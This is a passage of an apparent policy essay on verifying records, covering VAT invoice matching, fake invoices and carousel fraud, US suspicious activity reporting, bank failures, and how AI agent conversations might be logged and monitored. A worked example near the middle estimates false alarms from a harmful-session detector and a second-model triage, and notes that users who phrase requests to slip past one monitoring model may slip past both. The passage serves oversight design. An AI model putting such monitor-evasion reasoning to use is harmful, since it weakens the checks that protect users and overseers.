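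In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) describe a format for signed records of agent conversations. Their first goal is to assure readers that a recorded conversation is the one that took place. The records can hold the full text of messages, the agent's tool use and, where available, its written reasoning. The format is designed to work with outside transparency services, which resemble certificate logs, and with attestation from trusted hardware.

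Storing full text in the log would help an investigator far more than storing hashes, but it would also expose private conversations to anyone who gained access to the log. A format that can carry evidence from witnesses and trusted hardware does not ensure that a company uses either. A regulator that adopted one of these formats would still have to decide who receives the outside copies of the roots and how quickly the company must send them.

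## What tax invoice matching shows about records that check each other

The largest system that uses one party's records to find gaps in another's is value-added tax (VAT). *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) reports that more than 140 countries had a VAT by 2015, up from 47 in 1990. Governments adopted it partly because they believed it would make businesses check each other's honesty, though there was surprisingly little evidence for this at the time. Later studies suggest that the belief is about half right, and show fairly precisely where it is wrong.

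### A farmer, a miller and a baker

A business charges VAT on what it sells, subtracts the VAT it paid on what it bought, and sends the difference to the tax office. The subtracted amount is called a credit. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent. A farmer sells wheat to a miller for 100, the miller sells flour to a baker for 250, and the baker sells bread to the public for 400, all before tax.

| | Sales | Tax charged | Credit for tax paid | Sent to the tax office |
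|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Miller | 250 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Baker | 400 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | | | | 40 |

A 10 per cent sales tax on the bread would also raise 40. But under VAT each sale between businesses appears in two sets of books. The seller has a reason to understate the sale, because it owes tax on it, and the buyer has a reason to overstate it, because it gets a credit.

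If the miller reports sales of only 150, it pays 5 in tax instead of 15. But the baker still claims a credit of 25, while the miller has declared only 15 in tax on its sales, so an official who compares the two returns finds a gap of 10. The miller could ask the baker to record the lower price too, but the baker would then lose 10 in credit, as much as the miller saved.

Economists call VAT self-enforcing for this reason. Pomeranz thinks the word is misleading, because the businesses have nothing to fear unless an official might compare their records.

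### Three ways to break the chain

The person who eats the bread cannot claim a credit, so they have no use for an invoice. If the baker leaves 100 of cash sales off the return, the tax office loses 10 and nobody else's books contradict the baker's. The baker may then want to hide some flour purchases too, since a bakery that buys a lot of flour and sells little bread looks odd, and so no longer minds if the miller under-reports. Pomeranz points out that collusion can spread up the chain this way, but it has to start with a business that can hide its sales without anyone's help.

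The miller can also charge the baker 25 in tax, issue a proper invoice and disappear without paying. The farmer has paid 10 and the baker pays 15, so the tax office receives 25 instead of 40. The baker's claim still matches the invoice. If the miller filed a return before leaving, the two returns match as well. These matches show that the parties agree on how much tax was due, but not whether the miller paid it.

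A company that exists only on paper can also sell the baker an invoice for 100 of flour that doesn't exist. The baker claims a credit of 10, pays the company perhaps 3 for the invoice and keeps 7. The miller wanted its sales to look small only because it expected to pay tax on them. This company never intends to pay tax, so it will write whatever figure the baker asks for.

### Letters to Chilean firms

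Pomeranz tested the theory in two experiments with the Chilean tax authority. In the larger one, the authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, most of them in December 2008. The letter told them they had been selected for analysis and could face an audit if irregularities turned up. About 306,600 comparable firms got no letter. Over the next four months, the letter raised the median monthly VAT payment by 7.6 per cent. Two other letters, one about the authority's website and one appealing to civic duty, had no significant effect on the median, so the increase probably came from the threat of an audit.

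The extra tax came mainly from sales to the public. Pomeranz looked at about 133,000 firms that sold both to the public and to other businesses. The letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share of these firms reporting higher sales to the public than a year earlier. The change for sales to other businesses was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Pomeranz interprets this as evidence that the paper trail was already deterring evasion. An audit finds a hidden sale more easily when the buyer has a record of it, so if firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the threat of an audit should have had the most effect on sales to businesses. It had the least effect there, which suggests that firms had already been reporting those sales more honestly. The argument would fail if firms took the letter as a warning about shop sales in particular, though interviews before the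 mailing gave no sign of this.

Most Chilean firms at the time kept these records in handwritten books, which officials saw only during an audit. So the possibility alone that officials would compare records seems to have deterred a good deal of evasion.

The second experiment involved 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that the tax authority suspected of evasion. The authority warned a random half of them that an audit was coming. Because of administrative delays and a large earthquake, auditors eventually reached only about 27 per cent of the firms, but they identified 2,829 suppliers and customers from those firms' books. The warning raised the share of suppliers paying more VAT than a year earlier by 4.3 percentage points. Customers' payments did not change significantly. The theory predicts this pattern because a firm that expects an audit wants its purchases documented, and its suppliers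 then have to declare the sales.

But these firms had also been subject to VAT before the warning, and it had done little to make them report honestly. They were small and remote, and probably right to think that nobody would check. Pomeranz concludes that information works only together with deterrence.

Chile also partly addressed the problem of companies numbering their own records. The tax authority stamped and numbered blank receipts before firms used them, so a firm had to account for any missing number at its next audit. But if a firm made a sale without issuing a receipt, there was no gap in the numbers.

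### Paying shoppers to ask for receipts

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to fix the gap at the end of the chain, the sale to the consumer, by giving shoppers a reason to ask for a receipt. Under its Nota Fiscal Paulista programme, shoppers who gave an identity number at the till received lottery tickets and a small share of the tax. They could then check online whether the shop had reported the purchase, and complain if it had not.

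Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, estimated the effect by comparing retailers with wholesalers, which the programme affected much less. Retailers' reported sales rose by at least 21 per cent over four years. Retailers also reported higher expenses, which offset part of the gain, but tax revenue still rose by 9.3 per cent after the state had paid the rewards. A shop can collude more easily with one regular customer than with hundreds of strangers, any of whom might report it. The lottery probably helped because people overestimate small chances of winning.

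This is the best evidence that a government can create an opposed interest where none existed. The government had to pay to create that interest and make checking easy enough that ordinary shoppers would do it.

### Ecuador and the columns nobody could check

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happens after a comparison of records reveals a gap. They looked at Ecuador's corporate income tax, which firms pay on profit, though the tax authority got much of its outside information from VAT records. The authority added up the purchases each firm's customers reported, along with card sales and other data, and compared the total with the firm's declared revenue. Declared revenue was below that total in 24 per cent of all returns.

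In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent almost 8,000 emails asking firms with such gaps to correct their returns. Only 11 to 19 per cent did so in each round. Some emails never arrived, but most firms seem to have ignored theirs. Firms with large gaps were about as likely to respond as firms with small ones.

In the two rounds where the email stated how much revenue the authority knew about, firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between their return and the authority's figure. More than a third of all firms that filed a correction in those rounds matched the figure exactly. In the round where the email gave no figure, firms that raised their reported revenue added 36 cents per dollar. Stating the figure got more revenue onto the returns, but it also showed firms that they could stop at that amount, which was a minimum because many sales to the public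 left no outside record.

The firms then raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by about 4 cents for each dollar of the original gap. They most often increased "Other Administrative Costs", which officials could verify only by a full audit. Honest mistakes are a poor explanation for this, because 28 percent of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue.

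Firms elsewhere have done much the same. *Enforcement in Value Added Tax* (Mittal and Mahajan, 2017) cites an American study of small businesses whose card sales had become visible to the tax authority. Their reported receipts rose by 24 per cent, but they offset the increase by reporting higher expenses. *Impact of Third-party Reporting on Corporate Tax Evasion* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2025) finds that Indian firms reported both higher revenues and higher costs after the country introduced its national VAT in 2017, although some of those costs may have been real.

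Checking one figure on a tax return is therefore much less useful than it appears if the taxpayer can adjust another. A regulator that measures its success by the figure it checks will also overestimate how well it is doing. Judged by reported revenue alone, enforcement in Ecuador appeared very successful among the firms that responded.

### Companies that sell invoices

Fake invoices are a worse problem for matching, because they create no mismatch between the buyer's and seller's records. Tax officials call the firms that sell them ghost firms, invoice mills or bogus firms, depending on the country.

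*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) used data on individual transactions in Ecuador to identify who had bought from known ghost firms. About 5 per cent of firms used ghost invoices each year, and in those firms the invoices made up 14 per cent of purchases. The buyers were often large firms or firms with rich owners, so this was not mainly a matter of small traders struggling with paperwork. Many invoices fell just below the amount at which a payment would have to go through the financial system. Firms apparently kept them that low to avoid a bank transfer, which would have created another record, held by a party with no reason to lie.

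Pakistan cut the VAT rate on the supply chains of five major industries from 15 per cent to zero. Waseem (2023), in *Overclaimed refunds, undeclared sales, and invoice mills*, used the change to estimate how much tax these industries had been evading. A firm has little reason to hide sales or invent purchases when the rate is zero, so a sudden change in what it reports is a clue that it was misreporting before. Waseem put the evasion at 31 to 46 per cent of the revenue the tax should have raised. An important form of evasion was claiming refunds for tax the firms had never paid. The estimate shouldn't be applied to the whole country, because it covers only a few industries, and several of them were probably unusual in how much they could claim in refunds.

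The evidence from Delhi is less exact. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) describe shell companies that created false paper trails with genuine firms. They cite press estimates of about $300 million in lost tax in Delhi alone, but say the true extent was largely unknown. Officials could not tell how many firms were bogus beyond those they had caught.

### What matching did in Delhi

Delhi had VAT from 2005, but at first each firm reported only its total sales and purchases. Officials could compare a buyer's figures with a seller's only by auditing one of them and then asking everyone that firm had traded with, and a firm's chance of an audit was under 1 per cent. From 2012 firms had to list their transactions with each registered business. A computer compared the lists and sent both parties a notice when the lists didn't match.

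Mittal and Mahajan used tax returns from all registered firms over five years to measure the effect. They compared wholesalers, which sell mostly to other registered businesses, with retailers, whose customers file nothing. Average tax payments from wholesalers rose by 49.3 per cent relative to those from retailers, a very large effect for what was essentially an extra form.

However, about 90 per cent of the increase came from the top 1 per cent of wholesalers. A special unit of the tax office monitored nearly all of them. The same unit monitored most of the largest retailers, which showed no comparable increase, so close supervision was not enough by itself. Matching apparently was not enough by itself either, or the other 99 per cent of wholesalers would have paid much more. The two seem to have worked together, though the largest wholesalers also differ from the rest in other ways.

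In its first year, the new system also failed to check whether a firm's list of purchases added up to the total on its main return. Firms claimed more credit in the total than their own lists supported. The department corrected this the following year.

### India's national system

India replaced its state taxes with a national Goods and Services Tax (GST) on 1 July 2017, and planned to match every invoice from the start. Sellers would upload their sales invoices by the 10th of each month. Buyers would see them on a purchase statement and confirm, correct or add to them by the 15th, and both would file a final return by the 20th. If they could not settle a difference, the buyer would lose the tax credit.

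This system lasted only a few months, and little of it operated in practice. Businesses found the forms difficult and the website kept failing. On 10 November 2017 the GST Council, where the central and state governments jointly set the rules, suspended the purchase statement and the final return. Buyers kept claiming credits in a short summary return, where the amounts were largely self-declared. India's Comptroller and Auditor General reported in 2019 that withdrawing matching had left the system open to credit fraud, and that the government's planned compliance system was not functioning.

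The government brought matching back in stages. In October 2019 it capped a buyer's credits for invoices its suppliers had not reported at 20 per cent of its credits for invoices they had reported. The cap fell to 10 per cent in 2020 and 5 per cent in 2021, and since January 2022 buyers have been able to claim credits only for invoices their suppliers have reported. In October 2020 the government also began requiring companies with annual turnover above ₹5 billion to register each invoice on a government portal as they issued it. By August 2023 the threshold had fallen to ₹50 million. Since October 2024 buyers have been able to accept or reject each invoice online.

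Under the government's 2017 plan, the buyer would have submitted its own corrections and additions, giving officials two accounts to compare. In the new system, software fills in the buyer's statement from the seller's return. The buyer still has a strong reason to complain if an invoice is missing, but it complains to the seller. In the period studied in *Limits to VAT Self-Enforcement* (Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2025), a buyer had no simple way to report the missing credit or alert the tax office.

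### Honest buyers and late suppliers

Under that arrangement, the buyer helps enforce the tax without being paid for it. If the miller in the example files late, the baker cannot claim the credit of 25 and owes 40 that month instead of 15. The baker can press the miller to file, find another miller or pay the 40. The baker can also understate bread sales, because nobody else's record will contradict the lower figure.

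To test what buyers do, Gupta and colleagues worked with Delhi's tax department, which sent automated voice messages to randomly chosen taxpayers with a history of paying late. Some messages reminded them of the deadline and others warned them about penalties, while a control group got no call. On average the messages raised the share paying on time by 8 per cent. The warnings raised it by 11 per cent among buyers whose suppliers mostly filed on time. Among other buyers the increase was only about 2 per cent, which could be chance.

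The trial offers a good check on whether the second group was simply less responsible, because each taxpayer files two forms and only one involves a payment that depends on suppliers. The groups differed in punctuality only on that form. People in the second group were more punctual on the other form, where their suppliers' lateness cost them nothing.

Some of those who did start paying on time made up the loss in other ways. When they filed without all their credits, they were 13 per cent more likely to report that they owed no tax on their sales, and their net payments fell. They had already made the month's sales by then, so evasion is the natural explanation. Few buyers dropped a late supplier or got one to change, especially where they had few suppliers to choose from.

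The result counts against relying on customers to enforce a regulator's rules. India's invoice matching system is about as complete and fast as any country's, and the trial suggests that it can make otherwise willing taxpayers less compliant. However, the trial covered only Delhi taxpayers with a record of lateness, and buyers with reliable suppliers did respond as the theory predicts.

### Fake credits after matching

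Matching every claim to a supplier's return has not ended the trade in fake invoices, because a bogus supplier can file a return too. The Finance Ministry told Parliament in 2025 that central tax officers had detected about ₹1.79 trillion (roughly $21 billion) in credit fraud over the five years to March 2025. The amount detected each year fell to about ₹241 billion in 2022–23 before rising to ₹588 billion in 2024–25, three years after the last allowance for unmatched credits ended.

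These are amounts detected, so some of the rise may reflect harder work by the officers, who began national drives against fake registrations in 2023. The figures still show that large amounts of fraud survived under full matching, and the fraud has continued since. In April 2026 Delhi officers announced that they had arrested one person and found ₹606 million of false credits backed by ₹3.97 billion of invoices. The paper trail led to little more than an address in a co-working space, according to The Week's *Fake invoices of around ₹400 crore for ₹60 crore input tax credit* (2026).

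### Missing traders in Europe

The European version of the vanishing miller exploits the VAT rules for sales of goods between businesses in different EU countries. The seller charges no VAT, and the buyer accounts for the tax at home. Suppose, again with a 10 per cent rate, that a Dutch company buys phones worth €1 million from Belgium without paying VAT. It sells them to another Dutch company for €1 million plus €100,000 in tax, and disappears with the tax. The second company exports the phones, charges no VAT on the export and gets a refund of the €100,000 it paid, which the Dutch treasury never received.

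This is missing-trader fraud. If the phones go back to the Belgian seller, the group can send them round again, which is called carousel fraud. Ten circuits of a single consignment cost the treasury €1 million. Fraudsters usually add several more companies to the chain, some of which may be honest and unaware of the fraud.

In November 2022 the European Public Prosecutor's Office announced an investigation, called Admiral, into a network of this kind with estimated losses of €2.2 billion. The investigation had started with a Portuguese company that sold phones and tablets. The company's invoices and tax returns appeared to be in order, and little of the fraud was visible from Portugal alone. Investigators found it by tracing the company's connections to companies in other countries.

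Estimates of the total lost to missing-trader fraud vary widely. Europol long quoted losses of €40 billion to €60 billion a year. A more recent study for the European Commission put them at €12.5 billion to €32.8 billion. The Commission's 2025 report estimated that EU countries failed to collect €128 billion of VAT in 2023, or 9.5 per cent of what was due, but this includes losses from bankruptcies, mistakes and ordinary evasion as well as organised fraud. Nobody can measure missing-trader fraud directly, and the width of the newer range probably reflects how uncertain the total is.

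Several countries have dealt with this fraud by ensuring that the seller never holds the tax. For goods such as phones and computer chips, they make the buying business account for it instead. This stops that form of the fraud, but it gives up the main advantage of VAT, because no tax comes in until the last sale, which has no second record. Italy and Poland have used another method for some sales, in which the tax goes to the treasury or a restricted account and the seller gets only the price before tax.

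In March 2025 the EU adopted a package of laws called VAT in the Digital Age. From July 2030, a business that sells to a business in another member state will have to issue an electronic invoice, normally within 10 days of the sale, and send its details to the tax authority. It now files only a periodic summary, usually monthly. Countries that already have their own digital reporting systems must align them with the EU rules by 2035. The Commission expects the package to reduce VAT fraud by up to €11 billion a year.

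That figure is a forecast, and India's experience is a reason for caution about it. Faster data may let officials notice that a three-week-old company with no staff has bought €20 million of phones, and act before its first tax payment is due. They would be detecting the fraud mainly from a suspicious pattern rather than by matching buyers' and sellers' records, because a missing trader's invoices are consistent however quickly they are reported.

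### When cross-matching works

Matching records works only if the parties have opposed interests or at least one of them has no reason to lie. Mittal and Mahajan cite a Danish study that found almost no evasion of income tax on amounts that employers, banks and others reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. A large employer gains little by hiding one worker's wages, and too many people would know about it. An AI developer and a company that uses its model have no tax credit that sets their interests against each other, so lawmakers who wanted to compare their logs would have to find some other reason for one of them to be accurate.

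Matching also requires both parties to be registered, and registration has to be hard to fake. When a business sells to an unregistered business or to the public, India's tax system has no second record to compare. Two registered firms can even agree to record their trade as sales to unregistered ones. If registration is easy, anyone can register a fake business to act as the second party. India has therefore introduced biometric identity checks for applicants flagged as risky by its software, so the matching depends on a form of approval in advance.

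Records have to be compared while there is still time to act on the result. Ecuador sent its first notices about 2008 returns in August 2011. That is soon enough to bill an established company with a building and a bank account, but a ghost firm may last only a few months. Speed matters less when the threat of a later audit is credible, as Chile's handwritten books showed.

Somebody must then impose a substantial penalty. Ecuador's tax authority struggled to do this partly because the law let it prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered the notice by hand, and it had sent emails to save money. In an Indian state, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, trained software on several years of tax returns to identify firms that did not exist. Inspectors visited the addresses and found that the software was usually right. Yet the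 inspections led to no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax, partly because the software's results did not fit into the department's existing procedures.

Ecuador had more success when it stopped pursuing ghost firms and turned to the companies that had bought their invoices. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues report that this recovered a substantial amount of tax. A ghost firm has no assets and can reappear under another name, but its customer is usually a real business that plans to keep operating.

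## What financial transaction reporting shows about reading the records

Invoice matching gives officials two records of the same sale, and a computer can find where they disagree. When a bank suspects a customer of a crime, it sends the government a single report, with nothing to compare it to. That report is useful only if someone reads it, or finds it later while investigating something else. The United States has collected these suspicious activity reports from banks since 1996, and auditors have repeatedly tried to find out what happens to them.

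### From an odd deposit to a federal database

Suppose a café deposits $9,500 in cash every weekday, far more than a café its size could earn. American banks file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, so the owner may be keeping each deposit just below the limit. A fixed threshold is easy to check but also easy to evade, so the law also requires banks to use their judgement. A bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more that it suspects involve crime, are meant to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose.

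The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank must file within 30 days of first noticing the facts, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). Filing does not stop the payment. The bank may not tell the café's owner that the report exists, but regulators reminded banks in September that they may still ask a customer where the money came from (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

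FinCEN adds the report to a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Reading every suspicious activity report once, at ten minutes each, would take about 100,000 working days a year, or roughly 450 full-time employees. A large government could afford that, but investigating what the reports describe would take far more people.

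### How often investigators use the reports

Investigators mostly search the database for people they already have in mind. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches in 2025. Many were probably automated, since all but 2.5 million went through agencies' own computer systems. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched the database in 94 per cent of their cases, but only 11.7 per cent of the investigations they opened had started with a bank's filing, usually a suspicious activity report, so the database helps them build cases much more often than it helps them find new ones.

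The FBI arrested 5,957 people in 2025 who were connected to a report in the database, and about 39 per cent of its active investigations into complex financial crime had such a link. These figures do not show how many arrests depended on the reports. They count links to currency transaction reports, which any busy shop can generate, and a suspect may have a report on file that investigators did not need.

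To get better evidence, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. Its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72 per cent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or widening an existing case. But GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies usually keep no data on which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks what to send more of. A bank may therefore file thousands of reports a year without learning whether any were useful.

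About 1,400 users answered FinCEN's 2025 survey, and 91 per cent of those who query the data called it valuable. People who find a database useful are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, and FinCEN acknowledges that the low response rate may limit the results. GAO has told FinCEN to make its surveys more reliable, and has asked the Justice Department to develop government-wide data on how investigations turn out.

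GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that financial institutions filed about 167 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000 between 2014 and 2023, and that law enforcement opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90 per cent of the filings. Investigators probably open a larger share of suspicious activity reports, because a bank employee has already picked out those transactions.

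An unopened report may still have been worth filing, since nobody can tell in advance which customer will turn out to be a trafficker. But filing costs money. At the 11 banks GAO examined, the direct costs of complying with the reporting law ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million in 2018. These costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and under 1 per cent at the three largest. Many of the officials who might use the reports also lack direct access to them. According to GAO figures in American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, over 85 per cent of federal law enforcement agencies have direct access to the database, compared with 54 per cent of state agencies and 1 per cent of local ones.

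FinCEN gets its fastest results when a victim reports a fraud. It runs a separate programme for people tricked into sending money to criminals, in which it asks foreign authorities to stop the payment. In 2025 victims and their banks reported $362.6 million of losses to the programme. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million. Officials handling these cases know which payment to look for and have a reason to hurry, whereas a suspicious activity report tells them only that something may have been wrong up to two months earlier.

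### How fines can make reports useless

Banks can be fined for failing to report a money launderer, but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that if the fines are high enough, banks report transactions they hardly suspect, and investigators can no longer tell from the reports where to look.

The argument is easiest to follow with invented figures. A bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 10 are money laundering. Its staff flag 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 honest transfers. One in 12 of the 108 flagged transfers is therefore laundering, compared with one in 892 of the unflagged transfers. Each report costs the bank $100 to file. If the bank doesn't report a case of laundering, investigators have a 50% chance of uncovering it and fining the bank.

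For a flagged transfer, the expected cost of not reporting is the fine multiplied by 1/12 and by 1/2, which exceeds $100 once the fine is above $2,400. For an unflagged transfer, the first factor is 1/892 instead of 1/12, so the expected cost exceeds $100 only once the fine is above $178,400. If the fine is between these two figures, the bank reports only the 108 flagged transfers, and those reports are worth reading. If the fine is higher, the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, and investigators would do as well picking transfers at random. If the fine is below $2,400, the bank reports nothing and has no reason to watch its customers.

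Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report to $1, the upper limit would fall from $178,400 to $1,784. A $50,000 fine that used to produce 108 useful reports would then produce 1,000 useless ones. Better detection by the government has a similar effect, because it makes the bank more likely to pay a fine. Takáts concludes that fines for missed reports should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate worse crimes harder, which already puts more pressure on banks. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report and guaranteeing a period without fines to those that report well.

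Takáts's 2006 draft offers some evidence from the United States. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and 45,000 a year afterwards, yet prosecutions for money laundering had peaked in 1999. This fits the model, but it would also fit a change in prosecutors' priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Real reports also contain a written explanation, so a bank can indicate how strong its suspicion is, whereas in the model it can only report or not report.

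Italian data suggest otherwise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. An inspector can see whether a bank is monitoring its customers, and so can push it to monitor them more closely instead of just filing more reports. The American state laws on AI incidents also penalize missing reports but not needless ones, though they define an incident so narrowly that a flood of reports is unlikely.

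### A hundred harmful sessions among 100 million

Even an observer with no fear of fines would raise many false alarms if it were looking for something rare enough. Suppose people hold 100 million sessions a day with an AI service, and 100 of them are seriously harmful. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest would correctly flag 99 sessions a day and wrongly flag about 100,000.

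The detector catches 99 harmful sessions, but it also flags 0.1 per cent of the nearly 100 million harmless ones, or about 100,000. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 2,085 eight-hour working days, so the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers every day of the year. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in a million.

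A second AI model could read the alarms first. Suppose it dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones.

| | Detector alone | Detector, then a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 99 | 94 |
| False alarms | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Working days of human review | 2,085 | 23 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 1 | 6 |

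This very large saving is probably the best reason to think that AI records need not go unread as financial records have. But it assumes that the second model does not make the same mistakes as the first. If both tend to wrongly flag the same innocent conversations, such as those between chemistry students, the second might dismiss only half the false alarms, and human review would still take over 1,000 working days. Someone who has learned to phrase a request so that one model misses it may also get past the other.

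It would also be hard to discover that the second model was dismissing real alarms. If reviewers checked 500 of its dismissals every day, which would take ten person-days of work, they would find one of the five real cases about once every 40 days. Planting known harmful sessions among the alarms would be a quicker test, but only for the kinds of harm the testers had thought of.

Software can also find patterns that no single report reveals. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 filings about investment scams run from overseas, describing about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity. FinCEN's *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling* used three years of filings to identify warning signs such as payments along common migration routes. Mondaq's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus on Escalating AML Enforcement*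 quotes FinCEN's claim that its data processing now produces "decision-grade leads at scale". If so, the volume of reports is less of a burden than it was when Takáts wrote. People still have to follow up the leads, and Takáts's model suggests that banks will respond to better detection by filing even more.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Treasury officials now largely accept that banks file too many reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to four common questions, and John Hurley, the official in charge of the policy, said that reports should help law enforcement without "overwhelming the system with noise". According to the answers, a bank need not report a deposit merely because it is close to $10,000, or write down why it decided against filing a report. It also need not separately review a customer after filing one, a habit that grew out of a suggestion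 FinCEN made in 2000.

The last answer has a disadvantage: if a bank doesn't explain its decisions, an inspector can't later tell whether its staff looked at a transaction and found it innocent or never looked at all. A short note takes little time to write, and it may do more to hold banks accountable than another thousand doubtful reports.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed broader changes to the programmes that banks must run against money laundering. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a bank's programme can be effective even though it cannot detect every illicit transaction. Regulators would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. This resembles Takáts's fine-free period for banks that report well. The changes were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster, and would take effect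 a year after FinCEN adopted them. On 17 November, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), FinCEN proposed further changes to how banks check customers' identities.

Another reform may make the reports less useful. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from telling it who owns them. When a bank reports suspicious transfers by a shell company, investigators may again have to work out who owns it.

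### TD Bank and the transactions nobody monitored

Too few reports can be worse than too many. On 10 October 2024 the American arm of TD Bank pleaded guilty to breaking the reporting laws and conspiring to launder money. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not automatically monitor about 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Managers had kept compliance spending roughly flat while the business grew, although regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns.

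Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One brought in bags of cash and gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards. When one employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied that it was. The bank filed currency transaction reports on this network, but more than 500 of them left out the name of the man making the deposits. Investigators who searched for him would not have found those reports.

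FinCEN could not detect the gap from its database, because a bank that isn't looking for suspicious activity files no reports, just like a bank that looks and finds none. Prosecutors in New Jersey uncovered it through a criminal investigation of the man behind the cash deposits, who pleaded guilty in 2022, and then of his bank.

TD paid about $3 billion in all. FinCEN's share was nearly all of the $1.3 billion in penalties it imposed in its 2025 financial year. The bank also had to accept independent monitors, and its supervisor capped the size of its American business, which is closer to a licence restriction than to a fine. Regulators had already fined TD $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report transactions connected to a fraud, which was evidently not enough. In Takáts's terms, TD behaved like a bank facing fines that were too low, which is a reason to be careful about reducing them.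 The proposed rules try to avoid this by going easier on small mistakes while still punishing systemic failures. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage arm of UBS $125 million, its second penalty against the firm and, according to Morrison Foerster, its largest against a brokerage for breaking these laws.

### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, served thousands of customers from outside Estonia, many of them Russian or hidden behind British shell companies. When Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022, the Justice Department said the branch had moved $160 billion through American banks for these customers. In 2011 the branch held about 0.5 per cent of Danske's assets but earned 11 per cent of its profits before tax, which gave managers a financial reason not to ask questions.

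Bruun & Hjejle, the law firm Danske hired to investigate, reported in 2018 that head office in Copenhagen could not monitor the branch's transactions properly because the branch kept its records on its own computer system and many documents were in Estonian or Russian. Danske had planned to move the branch onto the group's system but decided in 2008 that this would cost too much. By then, Danske had already received warnings. In 2007, Russia's central bank had told the Danish authorities that the branch's customers were taking part in transactions of doubtful origin.

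Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske's trading business in the Baltic countries, finally compared the branch's records with a customer's financial filings. In December 2013 he told managers that the customer, a British partnership with large sums at the branch, had declared itself dormant. Internal auditors confirmed serious problems early the next year, and Estonia's financial supervisor inspected the branch and criticized it. American banks that handled the branch's dollar payments began to withdraw, the first in 2013 and others in 2015. Danske closed the last of the accounts in early 2016, more than two years after Wilkinson's warning, and later forfeited about $2 billion when it pleaded guilty.

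Danske admitted misleading the American banks when they asked about the branch's customers and controls. The banks could still protect themselves by refusing to do business with it, without first proving a crime. A company that supplies something its customer cannot do without, such as access to dollars, can act much faster than a court if it is willing to lose the income.

### Reconstructing the flash crash

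Stock market regulators have tried to remedy incomplete records by making everyone report everything to one place. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few moments earlier, some at a penny a share.

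The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published their findings on 30 September, almost five months later. A large investor had used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, and other traders had then withdrawn from the market. The exchanges and brokerages had kept records, but each in its own format. Their clocks were not synchronized, and nothing linked a customer's orders at one firm to the same customer's orders at another.

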